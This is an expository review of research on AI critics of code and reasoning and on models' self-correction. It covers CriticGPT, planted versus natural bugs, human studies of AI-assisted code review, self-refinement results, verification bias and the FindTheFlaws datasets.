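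Another comparison suggests that CriticGPT's training data helped. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on its usual data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. On natural errors, CriticGPT without the search had better recall and precision than this version. CriticGPT also found problems in answers to tasks other than code.

However, training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. If contractors rarely plant a type of bug because they don't think it makes a good one, the critic can learn to leave it out, and a test on more bugs from the same contractors would not reveal the problem.

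### Planted bugs and natural ones

The contractors' bugs were more severe than the natural errors in the study and harder for people to find. Part of this difference is due to selection, because the natural set contained only errors that somebody had already caught. To check whether editing left obvious traces, the researchers trained discriminators to tell edited code from unedited code, which small models struggled to do. Even in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics found the planted bug about 54% of the time, so the critics were not simply detecting the same signs of tampering as the discriminator.

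Automatically planted bugs can be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether computer hardware designs written in the language Verilog were correct. Forty-two of the designs had two faulty versions, one with a mistake that a model had made while writing the code and one with a single automatic change, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out, whereas a model's mistake is part of code that it generated to look right.

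How hard a planted bug is to find depends on how it was made. Contractors who have to write bugs that a critic misses produce harder ones than a program that swaps operators. Neither method reproduces the mix of errors that models make on their own.

In Mahmud's test, the reviewers raised false alarms at almost the same rate with both kinds of bug, since the correct designs were the same. They rejected about 22% of the correct designs in one comparison and 21% in the other. Across all 114 pairs of designs, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. A test with only faulty code would not have measured the false alarms, which were the more common error.

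Mahmud also checked whether reviewers rejected faulty designs for the right reason. They named the actual defect in 94% of cases, but weak reviewers did much worse. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs buggy and correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Without a record of the flaw, such a reviewer would appear far better at critique than it is. Some of the records were also wrong. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "buggy" version behaved like the correct one and failed only because of quirks of the simulator. Those six had accounted for half of the apparent misses.

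*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap that is harder to interpret. The study tested five models on 100 short pieces of code with automatically planted flaws and on 50 real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted flaws and 0.066 on the real changes, on a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect.

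The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones, so length could explain much of the drop. The labels are also doubtful, because the researchers treated each passage that a bug fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, and real fixes often include reformatting and other unrelated edits. The same model scored 0.364 on another collection of 50 real pull requests, with comments selected by people. That is still far below 0.847, but it suggests that poor labels caused part of the drop.

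The CriticGPT results are also limited to short code. The edited answers in the model's training data averaged about 400 tokens, roughly a page of code, and none required a reviewer to look through several files. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, with no single passage to highlight. The search rewards critiques for each passage they highlight, so it is poorly suited to such bugs.

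Small experiments can also produce misleading results. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that an apparent result about planted defects disappeared after a statistical correction. The experiment ran each review method three times on each case, and all three runs had the same outcome in 21 of 32 combinations of method and case. Repeated runs on one bug therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of runs on different bugs. With so few cases, the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if one method won about 80% of the time.

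### Models that plant the bugs

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert bugs, hoping these would resemble models' ordinary mistakes more closely than bugs inserted by people do. Later researchers have tried this to train models that repair code. Repair is related to critique but easier to score, because the repaired program must pass its tests.

Simply asking a model to plant bugs does not work well. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), where one model both injects and fixes bugs, this produced superficial one-line bugs.

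In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for making bugs that it could repair on some attempts but not all. The model edits a correct program so that it fails a test, then tries four times to repair it. As the model improves at repair, it has to produce harder bugs to earn the reward.

The bugs became harder but less realistic. Practising on them made the model better at repairing other models' bugs but worse at repairing bugs written by people. The tests that confirmed a program was broken couldn't check whether anyone would break it in that way. Choi and colleagues then mixed 900 reference bugs from people and models into the repair practice, and gave the bug-writing model a bonus for edits that resembled them. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play, with gains on both human and model bugs.

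These results suggest that people developing a critic can't rely on a model to invent realistic flaws with only a test suite to guide it. They still need a collection of natural errors, though perhaps not a very large one.

### Whether critiques improve decisions

McAleese and colleagues assume that people who catch more bugs will give better ratings, and that better ratings will produce better models. They did not test this by training one coding assistant with the help of critiques and another without. They note that critics might remove some human biases from the ratings while adding new ones. If raters consistently accept the same false complaint, a model trained on their ratings will learn to avoid something harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws.

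The study tested the first assumption on a small scale. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and they could not run the code. Seeing a model's critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little compute, since they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution. The experiment also used an early critic without the search. Still, Saunders and colleagues likewise found that model critiques gave no clear help when people had to choose between two summaries.

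An experiment with 29 professional developers gives another reason for caution. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 short programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs. The developers reviewed the programs without help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted issue but presented as automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews.

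| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, but the developers who received them found almost no others and concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned. Their reviews contained more issues overall, but most of the extra ones were minor. Neither kind of help saved time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

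The contractors in the CriticGPT study also rarely added comments of their own, but the critic they used found many more bugs. The two experiments suggest that when people start from a critic's list, the number of bugs they find depends mostly on how many are on the list. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after a person has finished their own. Developers who were given the complete review accepted correct comments, but that review contained no false ones, so this condition could not test whether they would reject them.

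In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a model. An assertion is a statement in a program about what should be true when it runs, such as that a list is in order. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Assertions differ from critiques, but both make specific claims about code that a reader has to check. If programmers are this poor at recognising false claims, they could easily accept a hallucinated bug as real.

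In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants proposed code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Some recommendations came alone, some with review comments, and some with both comments and explanations next to the relevant code. Participants trusted the version with explanations most, giving it 3.99 out of 5, but agreed most often with the version that had only comments, 89% of the time. The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may have led people to question the advice more. Agreement and trust don't measure accuracy, so these figures don't show which version led to better decisions.

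*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) has a similar limitation. Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start to one that waited for their questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues warn against starting with an AI review.

Researchers can't repeat the CriticGPT study exactly, because OpenAI did not release its dataset. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still lists comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together as future work. These comparisons would also examine whether AI help directs reviewers to important problems or encourages shallow reviews.

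## Experiments on models checking their own answers

In most of the experiments on summaries and code, people read the critiques and decided what to do with them. Developers would need far less human labour if a model could find and fix the flaws in its own answers unaided. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether models can do this, and the results depend heavily on the task and on how good the first answer was.

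Saunders and colleagues had already studied part of the question in 2022, when they asked whether a model that can tell a bad answer from a good one can also explain what is wrong with the bad one.

### Generating, discriminating and criticizing

Researchers compared three skills of the same model: writing answers (the generator, G), judging whether an answer contains flaws (the discriminator, D) and writing critiques (the critic, C). Because these skills produce very different outputs, they measured how much each one helps in choosing between the model's answers.

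For G, the model writes one answer. For D, it writes N answers, and the researchers keep the one the discriminator rates as least likely to be flawed. For C, it writes N answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the mildest valid criticism. On the artificial tasks, an oracle replaces the person. The main experiments used N = 2.

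The score is a win rate, meaning how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same generator, with a tie counted as half a win. G always scores 0.5 because it is compared with itself. D and C can score at most 1 − 1/(2N). A selector reaches this limit if it always picks the best of the N answers and its choice is compared with one drawn at random from the same N. The two are the same answer with probability 1/N, which makes a tie, and otherwise the chosen answer wins. The win rate is then (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N) = 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.75 when N is 2.

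If answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate is

(1 + s − g) / 2

where g is the accuracy of single answers and s is the accuracy after selection. Suppose 60% of single answers are right. Then 36% of pairs contain two right answers, 16% contain two wrong ones, and 48% contain one of each. Selection matters only in the mixed pairs. A discriminator that chooses correctly in 75% of them reaches an accuracy of 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.72. A critic whose critiques lead to the right choice in 65% of them reaches 0.36 + 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.672.

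| | Right choices in mixed pairs | Accuracy after selection | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (no selection) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Critic | 65% | 0.672 | 0.536 |
| Discriminator | 75% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Perfect selector | 100% | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The *CD gap* is the discriminator's win rate minus the critic's, here 0.024. The GD gap is D minus G, here 0.06, and the GC gap is C minus G, here 0.036. Even a perfect selector scores only 0.62 in this example, because more than half of the pairs contain two equally good answers. The CD gap is therefore a fifth of the difference in win rate between no selection and perfect selection.

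### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Selecting answers by D or C consistently improved them, except on tasks the models could not do at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the true-or-false logic puzzle. It was negative for addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions where a critique names a wrong answer and gives the right one. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it stayed about the same on summaries.

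A positive gap suggests that the model detects some flaws without putting them into words. People who rely on its critiques would miss these flaws. Saunders and colleagues compare the gap to telling cats from dogs, which people do at a glance, though they may not be able to explain why a particular photo shows a cat rather than a dog.

For summaries, another possible explanation is labeler style. The labelers whose summaries the model imitated probably differed in skill, so the discriminator could predict from a careless labeler's style that a summary has flaws, without detecting any particular one. The critic would then have no detected flaw to describe. Style is an unlikely explanation for 3-SAT, where an answer is just a list of variables marked true or false.

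The gap also depends on how many critiques the model writes. The main comparison used one critique per answer. When people saw eight, C improved but still seemed to fall short of D.

The negative gaps probably arise because the oracle helps the critic. Suppose the model wrongly claims that the sixth digit of a sum should be 4. The oracle rejects this critique, so the mistake does no harm. If the model names the right digit by luck, the oracle confirms it. The critic can therefore benefit from low-confidence guesses, while the discriminator gets no such check.

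In another test, the model judged its own critiques, with nobody checking them. The researchers took pairs of honest and misleading summaries from the experiment with human labelers and had the model pick the honest one, either with its discriminator or by writing several critiques of each summary and comparing the helpfulness scores it gave to the best ones. Writing more critiques made its choices more accurate, but never as accurate as the discriminator's. This was not strictly self-critique, because people had written the summaries.

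Saunders and colleagues still see a case where a critic could beat a discriminator. If no labeler knows about a common security hole, they will mark code containing it as sound, and a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to do the same. But a critic might describe the hole well enough for the labelers to recognise it.

### Rewriting an answer after a self-critique

A model can also use a critique to refine an answer. Saunders and colleagues compared refinements written with a self-critique to *direct refinements*, where the model rewrites its answer without one. The model could keep the original if its own discriminator scored it higher.

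Small models gained almost nothing from refining their summaries, either directly or with a critique. Their refinements were especially poor when the researchers made them use the new version. Large models improved their summaries with both methods. Refinements with a critique seemed to beat direct ones, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful.

That comparison favours critiques, because the model used extra computation to write and rank several of them. When it instead wrote eight direct refinements and kept the best, the results were as good or possibly better. The critiques helped, but the same computation might have helped as much without them. Later studies of self-correction had the same problem.

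The researchers also found that larger models were better at critiquing their own answers, even though those answers had fewer obvious flaws. Labelers found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. When a summary did have flaws, the larger models' self-critiques were more often helpful. This gave some reason to hope that self-critique would keep improving as models grew.

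### The dispute over self-correction

*Self-correction* means that a model revises its own answer. Researchers call it *intrinsic* if the model gets no outside help, such as test results, a web search or a hint that the answer is wrong.

The best-known case for self-checking is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The method uses one model and three prompts, with no extra training. The model writes an answer, then writes feedback that names specific phrases and suggests specific changes, then rewrites the answer. It repeats the last two steps up to four times, with all earlier drafts and feedback in view.

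Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 15.0 to 45.0. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics answers.

The largest reported gain was in dialogue replies, where GPT-4 went from 25.4 to 74.6. These numbers are shares of a single comparison, in which the judge preferred the original reply 25.4% of the time and the refined reply 74.6%. If refinement had made no difference, each share would have been about 50%, so the reported gain of 49.2 points is twice the distance from an even split. GPT-4 also did some of the judging, and its preferences on this task had a reported correlation of 71% with people's.

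The feedback seemed to matter. At reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback such as a bare request to improve, and 0 with none. The scores for speeding up code were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested reasoning instead. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and then answered again. In one version, the researchers used the known right answers to stop the process as soon as the model was correct, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

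| | First answer | Stopped when right | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Accuracy can't fall if reviewing stops when the answer is right, because the model never gets to change a right answer. The common-sense questions were also multiple choice, so a model that had to continue could infer that its last choice was wrong. Without this help, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The request for a review may have caused its sharp drop in accuracy on the common-sense questions by pushing it towards another plausible option. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the request on two other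 models, but these didn't make reviewing worthwhile either.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of the gains in *Self-Refine*. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that required using all the given words, but their feedback prompt explained the requirements better than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

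They also compared mutual criticism with majority voting, using nine responses per problem for each method. Three copies of a model that criticized each other's mathematics over two rounds got 83.0% of the problems right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

A model that fails to correct its own answers may be unable to find the mistakes or unable to repair them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap, with the first wrong step in each marked. GPT-4 was the best model at finding that step and was right 53% of the time. PaLM 2 was right at most 25% of the time when checking its own solutions.

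The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. The model rewrote that step, with some randomness, until the result was different, and then completed the solution from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model started again from a random step. Giving the location also revealed that there was a mistake, which the model might not have noticed. The model never had to understand what was wrong, so the experiment shows that retrying the right step often works, but not that the model can repair a flaw from a description of it.

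Even when given the correct location of the mistake, the method turned up to 11% of right answers into wrong ones. This was possible because some solutions reach the right answer despite a mistaken step. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task, the method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that no major study had shown prompted models improving their own answers on general tasks in a fair test. Some studies had used the right answers to guide the corrections, and others had started from needlessly weak answers. In experiments on removing toxic language, for example, researchers often had not asked the model to avoid it in its first answer. Some of the prompts used to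 produce first answers in *Self-Refine* contained examples with wrong labels.

Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. If it has to combine four numbers to make 24, it can check the arithmetic. They also found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after training on large collections of critiques. Saunders and colleagues were motivated by the idea that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid, which Kamoi and colleagues therefore accept only for certain tasks.

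These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no gain in mathematics, but gains of more than five points when an outside source told the model its answer was wrong. Their large gains came partly from tasks such as dialogue, which have no right answer and were scored by someone's preference. Huang and colleagues did not test those tasks. A revised reply may well be better, but a judge may also prefer it for being longer or more enthusiastic.

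### What changed with reasoning models

The models in that dispute usually gave a short solution and stopped. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer, often check their work without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found such phrases in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

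Models that check their own answers often leave them unchanged. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and located every point where the model reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

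A model should keep an answer that is already right, so the 90% figure alone is not a sign of failure. The method misses mistakes that a model catches before reaching its first answer. On harder problems, the first answer came later in the solution, so more of the useful checking may have happened before it. Still, the small rise in accuracy shows that rechecking a finished answer contributed little. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call this kind of checking "superficial reflection" and train models to criticize themselves more effectively.

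Explicitly asking a model to revise its answer can still help on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on logic puzzles like 3-SAT, hard reasoning tasks from BBEH, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models revised their puzzle answers directly, but on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam they wrote a critique of each answer before revising it. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after revision for three of the models.

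| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last column shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fourth. Most scores rose, a clear change from 2023. The largest and most reliable gains were on the logic puzzles, where a model can verify an answer by checking each clause of the formula. Within BBEH, too, the average gain was larger on tasks that two other models had rated as easier to verify.

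A model can switch many of its answers with little change in accuracy. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. It had started with 35% right, so it lost more than a third of its right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it lost about three quarters of its initially right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly. On the logic puzzles, no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the questions.

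Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as a majority vote among several fresh answers. Some of the gains may therefore come from the extra computation, regardless of the quality of the critique.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) gives more direct evidence about critique by comparing revision with and without a separate critique step. The critique step raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On a much harder set, accuracy rose from 0% to 6.67%, or only two of 30 problems. A larger model trained for mathematics gained about two points on several tests. These gains are modest, but they suggest that writing out the flaws helped these models revise.

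### Why accurate models have little to gain

A revision can only repair wrong answers and can only spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the result as a formula. If a model starts with accuracy A, repairs a share R of its wrong answers and spoils a share H of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − A)R − AH

Revision therefore helps only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A). At 60% accuracy, the model has to repair wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and at 95% accuracy, at more than 19 times that rate.

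Zhang measured these rates for 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 89% of its original answers were right, it still made more new errors (159) than corrections (122), and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

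Reasoning models also gain more from revision when they have more wrong answers to repair. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, got 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems right at first. Revision repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31. About half of its first solutions hit a length limit before it finished reasoning, so this may not be a fair test of what it can do. It gained 7.3 points on the questions about cause and effect, where it had more wrong answers to repair.

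The formula also fits the results in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science. Across five models without long reasoning, self-correction made 342 answers worse and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but only 1.1% on hard ones.

Some large gains still deserve the suspicion that Kamoi and colleagues recommend. In Zhang's tests, revision raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics from 17.4% to 43.0%. But the model normally solves most such problems when it works step by step, so much of the gain may have come from a poor first attempt.

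The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different requests to reconsider. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. After forceful requests to switch, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A model could avoid much of this damage by revising only when its first answer is likely to be wrong. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide when to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. In one case, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. In another, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when only the selected answers were revised. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't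 show that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

### Favouritism toward a model's own answers

Self-critique may also fail because a model is too likely to judge its own solutions correct. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models and nine kinds of task. One model solved a problem, and then the same model or another one reasoned about the solution and judged it correct or incorrect. The judging model resembles the discriminator of Saunders and colleagues, except that it first writes out its reasoning, which may include critiques.

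Their main measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose 60% of solutions are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 13 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong ones, 63% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of only 3 points.

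Models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. The most accurate models were therefore good at checking other models' work but gained no more than weaker ones from checking their own.

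Favouritism is one explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest another, that the reasoning models have already checked their answers while solving the problem. The remaining mistakes are the ones this checking missed, so a second check by the same model is likely to miss them too. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that if a model makes a mistake because it doesn't know some fact, it can't find the mistake by consulting what it knows.

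*Verification Mirage* (2026) tries to separate models' general preference for their own answers from blindness to their own errors. It compares how readily models accept their own and other models' answers to questions about medical images. Models could favour their own answers whether these were right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones. A general preference for their own style would not explain that difference, but making the same mistake when answering and checking would, because a model that misreads an image once is likely to misread it again.

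*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no bias in four models that revised text to meet instructions, where anyone can check whether the instructions were met. According to its review of earlier work, the bias is clearest when models score or compare the quality of free-form text. A model is therefore more likely to be biased when it criticizes its own essay than when it counts the words in it, and readers have no right answer against which to check the criticism.

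## Test sets of reasoning with known errors

Most tests of self-checking score only a verdict or a final answer, so they can't show whether a model rejected flawed work for the right reason. Researchers test this with solutions in which someone has recorded what each error is or where it occurs.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes a short algebra problem that illustrates the difference. The task is to decide whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation a ∗ b = a + b + 3. One requirement is that (a ∗ b) ∗ c always equals a ∗ (b ∗ c), which holds here because both equal a + b + c + 6. The flawed solution leaves out the last 3 when it expands the second expression, and concludes that the numbers are not a group. Its next step correctly identifies −3 as the identity, the element that leaves every other element unchanged.

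*Detecting* a flaw means saying that the solution is wrong, *locating* it means naming the faulty step, and *explaining* it means saying what is wrong there, in this case the missing 3. A critic that rejects this solution because the identity should be 0 has detected the flaw but not located or explained it, and its reason is false because a ∗ 0 is a + 3. A critic that names the faulty step but claims that (a ∗ b) ∗ c should be a + b + c + 3 has located the flaw but explained it incorrectly. A person who checks the complaint about the identity and finds it false may then accept the bad proof.

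Critics often reject flawed work for false reasons. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), a model that checked its own answers to graduate-level science questions rejected 75 wrong solutions but identified the actual error in only 19. The paper calls the other 56 "lucky catches". On competition mathematics, the model found the actual error in 30 of 117 rejected solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that reviewers considered 30% to 75% of a weak judge's correct rejections lucky, depending on the format. In an extreme case from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), an untrained checker rejected the wrong answer 6, claiming that the right answer was "actually 6".

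Stronger models can also reject faulty work for the wrong reason. Mahmud describes how GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a hardware design with a faulty reset, but blamed a piece of valid syntax and never mentioned the reset.

### The five datasets in FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues built their collection for research on scalable oversight. They argue that researchers in this field mostly measure whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and focus far less on whether the judge has found the real problem. The flaws in their five datasets arise in different ways.

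| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics, physics and other fields, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 corrupted solutions by experts | The researchers reviewed and revised every one |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question |
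| CELS | 452 short arguments about law, surgery and the language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for assigned answers, half of them wrong | Two or three experts per sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | Experts, mostly with doctorates |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with a faulty program | GPT-4 planted a bug | Test runs and two programmers |

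The medical answers contain only natural errors, but the experts were least reliable on them. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each agreed with the exam's answer key on only 51% to 59% of the questions. The researchers excluded the 97 questions for which neither clinician chose the official answer and scored models on the remaining 222.

Lojban is a constructed language with few speakers. Each question asks which of two sentences is grammatical. A program can confirm the answer, but only people who know the language can judge an argument for it. One of the two experts who judged the arguments had chaired the committee that defines Lojban. In the paper's example, a model chose the right sentence, but both experts faulted two of the nine statements in its argument. One of these treated "ku", a word that closes a phrase, as the start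 of one.

For the science questions, the researchers asked experts to write errors that could fool a non-expert with internet access. They also asked for a clear first error, so that other experts would agree on where it was.

Python650 tests whether models can criticize arguments about programs as well as the programs themselves. One program should print the heights of the three tallest mountains, but it skips repeated values, so heights of 900, 900 and 800 produce only two lines. In its argument for the program, GPT-4 mentions the unnecessary check for repeats but wrongly says that it does no harm. Both programmers objected to that claim.

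### Model scores and expert estimates

The researchers tested five models, all much weaker than today's best. The table shows how often each critic's account of the error matched the experts'.

| Material | Best model | Llama 3.3 70B | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66.2% (o3-mini) | 5.0% | 34.4% |
| Law | 81.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 34.7% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% (o3-mini) | 44.9% | 84.6% |
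| Lojban | 71.5% (o3-mini) | 35.0% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about programs | 60.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 32.9% | 59.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 65.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics and related fields | 74.7% (o3-mini) | 48.4% | 92.6% |

Recchia and colleagues conclude that the leading models already matched or exceeded their estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, with Lojban as the clear exception. Much stronger models have appeared since, so even Lojban may no longer be hard.

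The estimates differ considerably in quality. The figure for medicine comes from individual clinicians, who often disagreed with one another. The figure for arguments about programs is roughly how often one programmer's objections matched another's. A model that beats these figures agrees with one expert more often than a second expert does, but this doesn't show that it finds errors better than experts do.

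For science and mathematics, there was no second group of experts. Instead, the researchers gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to name the first error. This is much easier than finding the error from the flawed solution alone, so these two figures are closer to an upper limit than to a human score.

Detection scores alone would have been misleading. On the science questions, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 41%. o3-mini rejected 96% and identified the first error in 62%, but it also rejected 45% of the correct solutions, so its high detection rate came partly from a general tendency to reject solutions.

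The hardest task used arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model's objections matched the programmers' 24% of the time, and one programmer's matched another's only 26% of the time. Critics had no wrong conclusion to alert them to an earlier mistake. Critics of arguments on conceptual questions lack that clue too, because nobody can look up whether the conclusion is right.

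### Using a model to match explanations

A critique can describe the same error as the expert's note in different words, so a grader has to decide whether the two match. Recchia and colleagues used a model as the grader. They call it Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the version they list is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both were also among the models they tested. They acknowledge that the grader may favour certain styles of explanation.

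Mahmud measured this kind of bias by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same explanations. Each graded explanations from its own model family more leniently, by up to 9 points in Claude's case. Mahmud therefore used a model from a third company to settle disagreements, and a person checked all 50 explanations that the models had labelled false and agreed with 48 of the labels.

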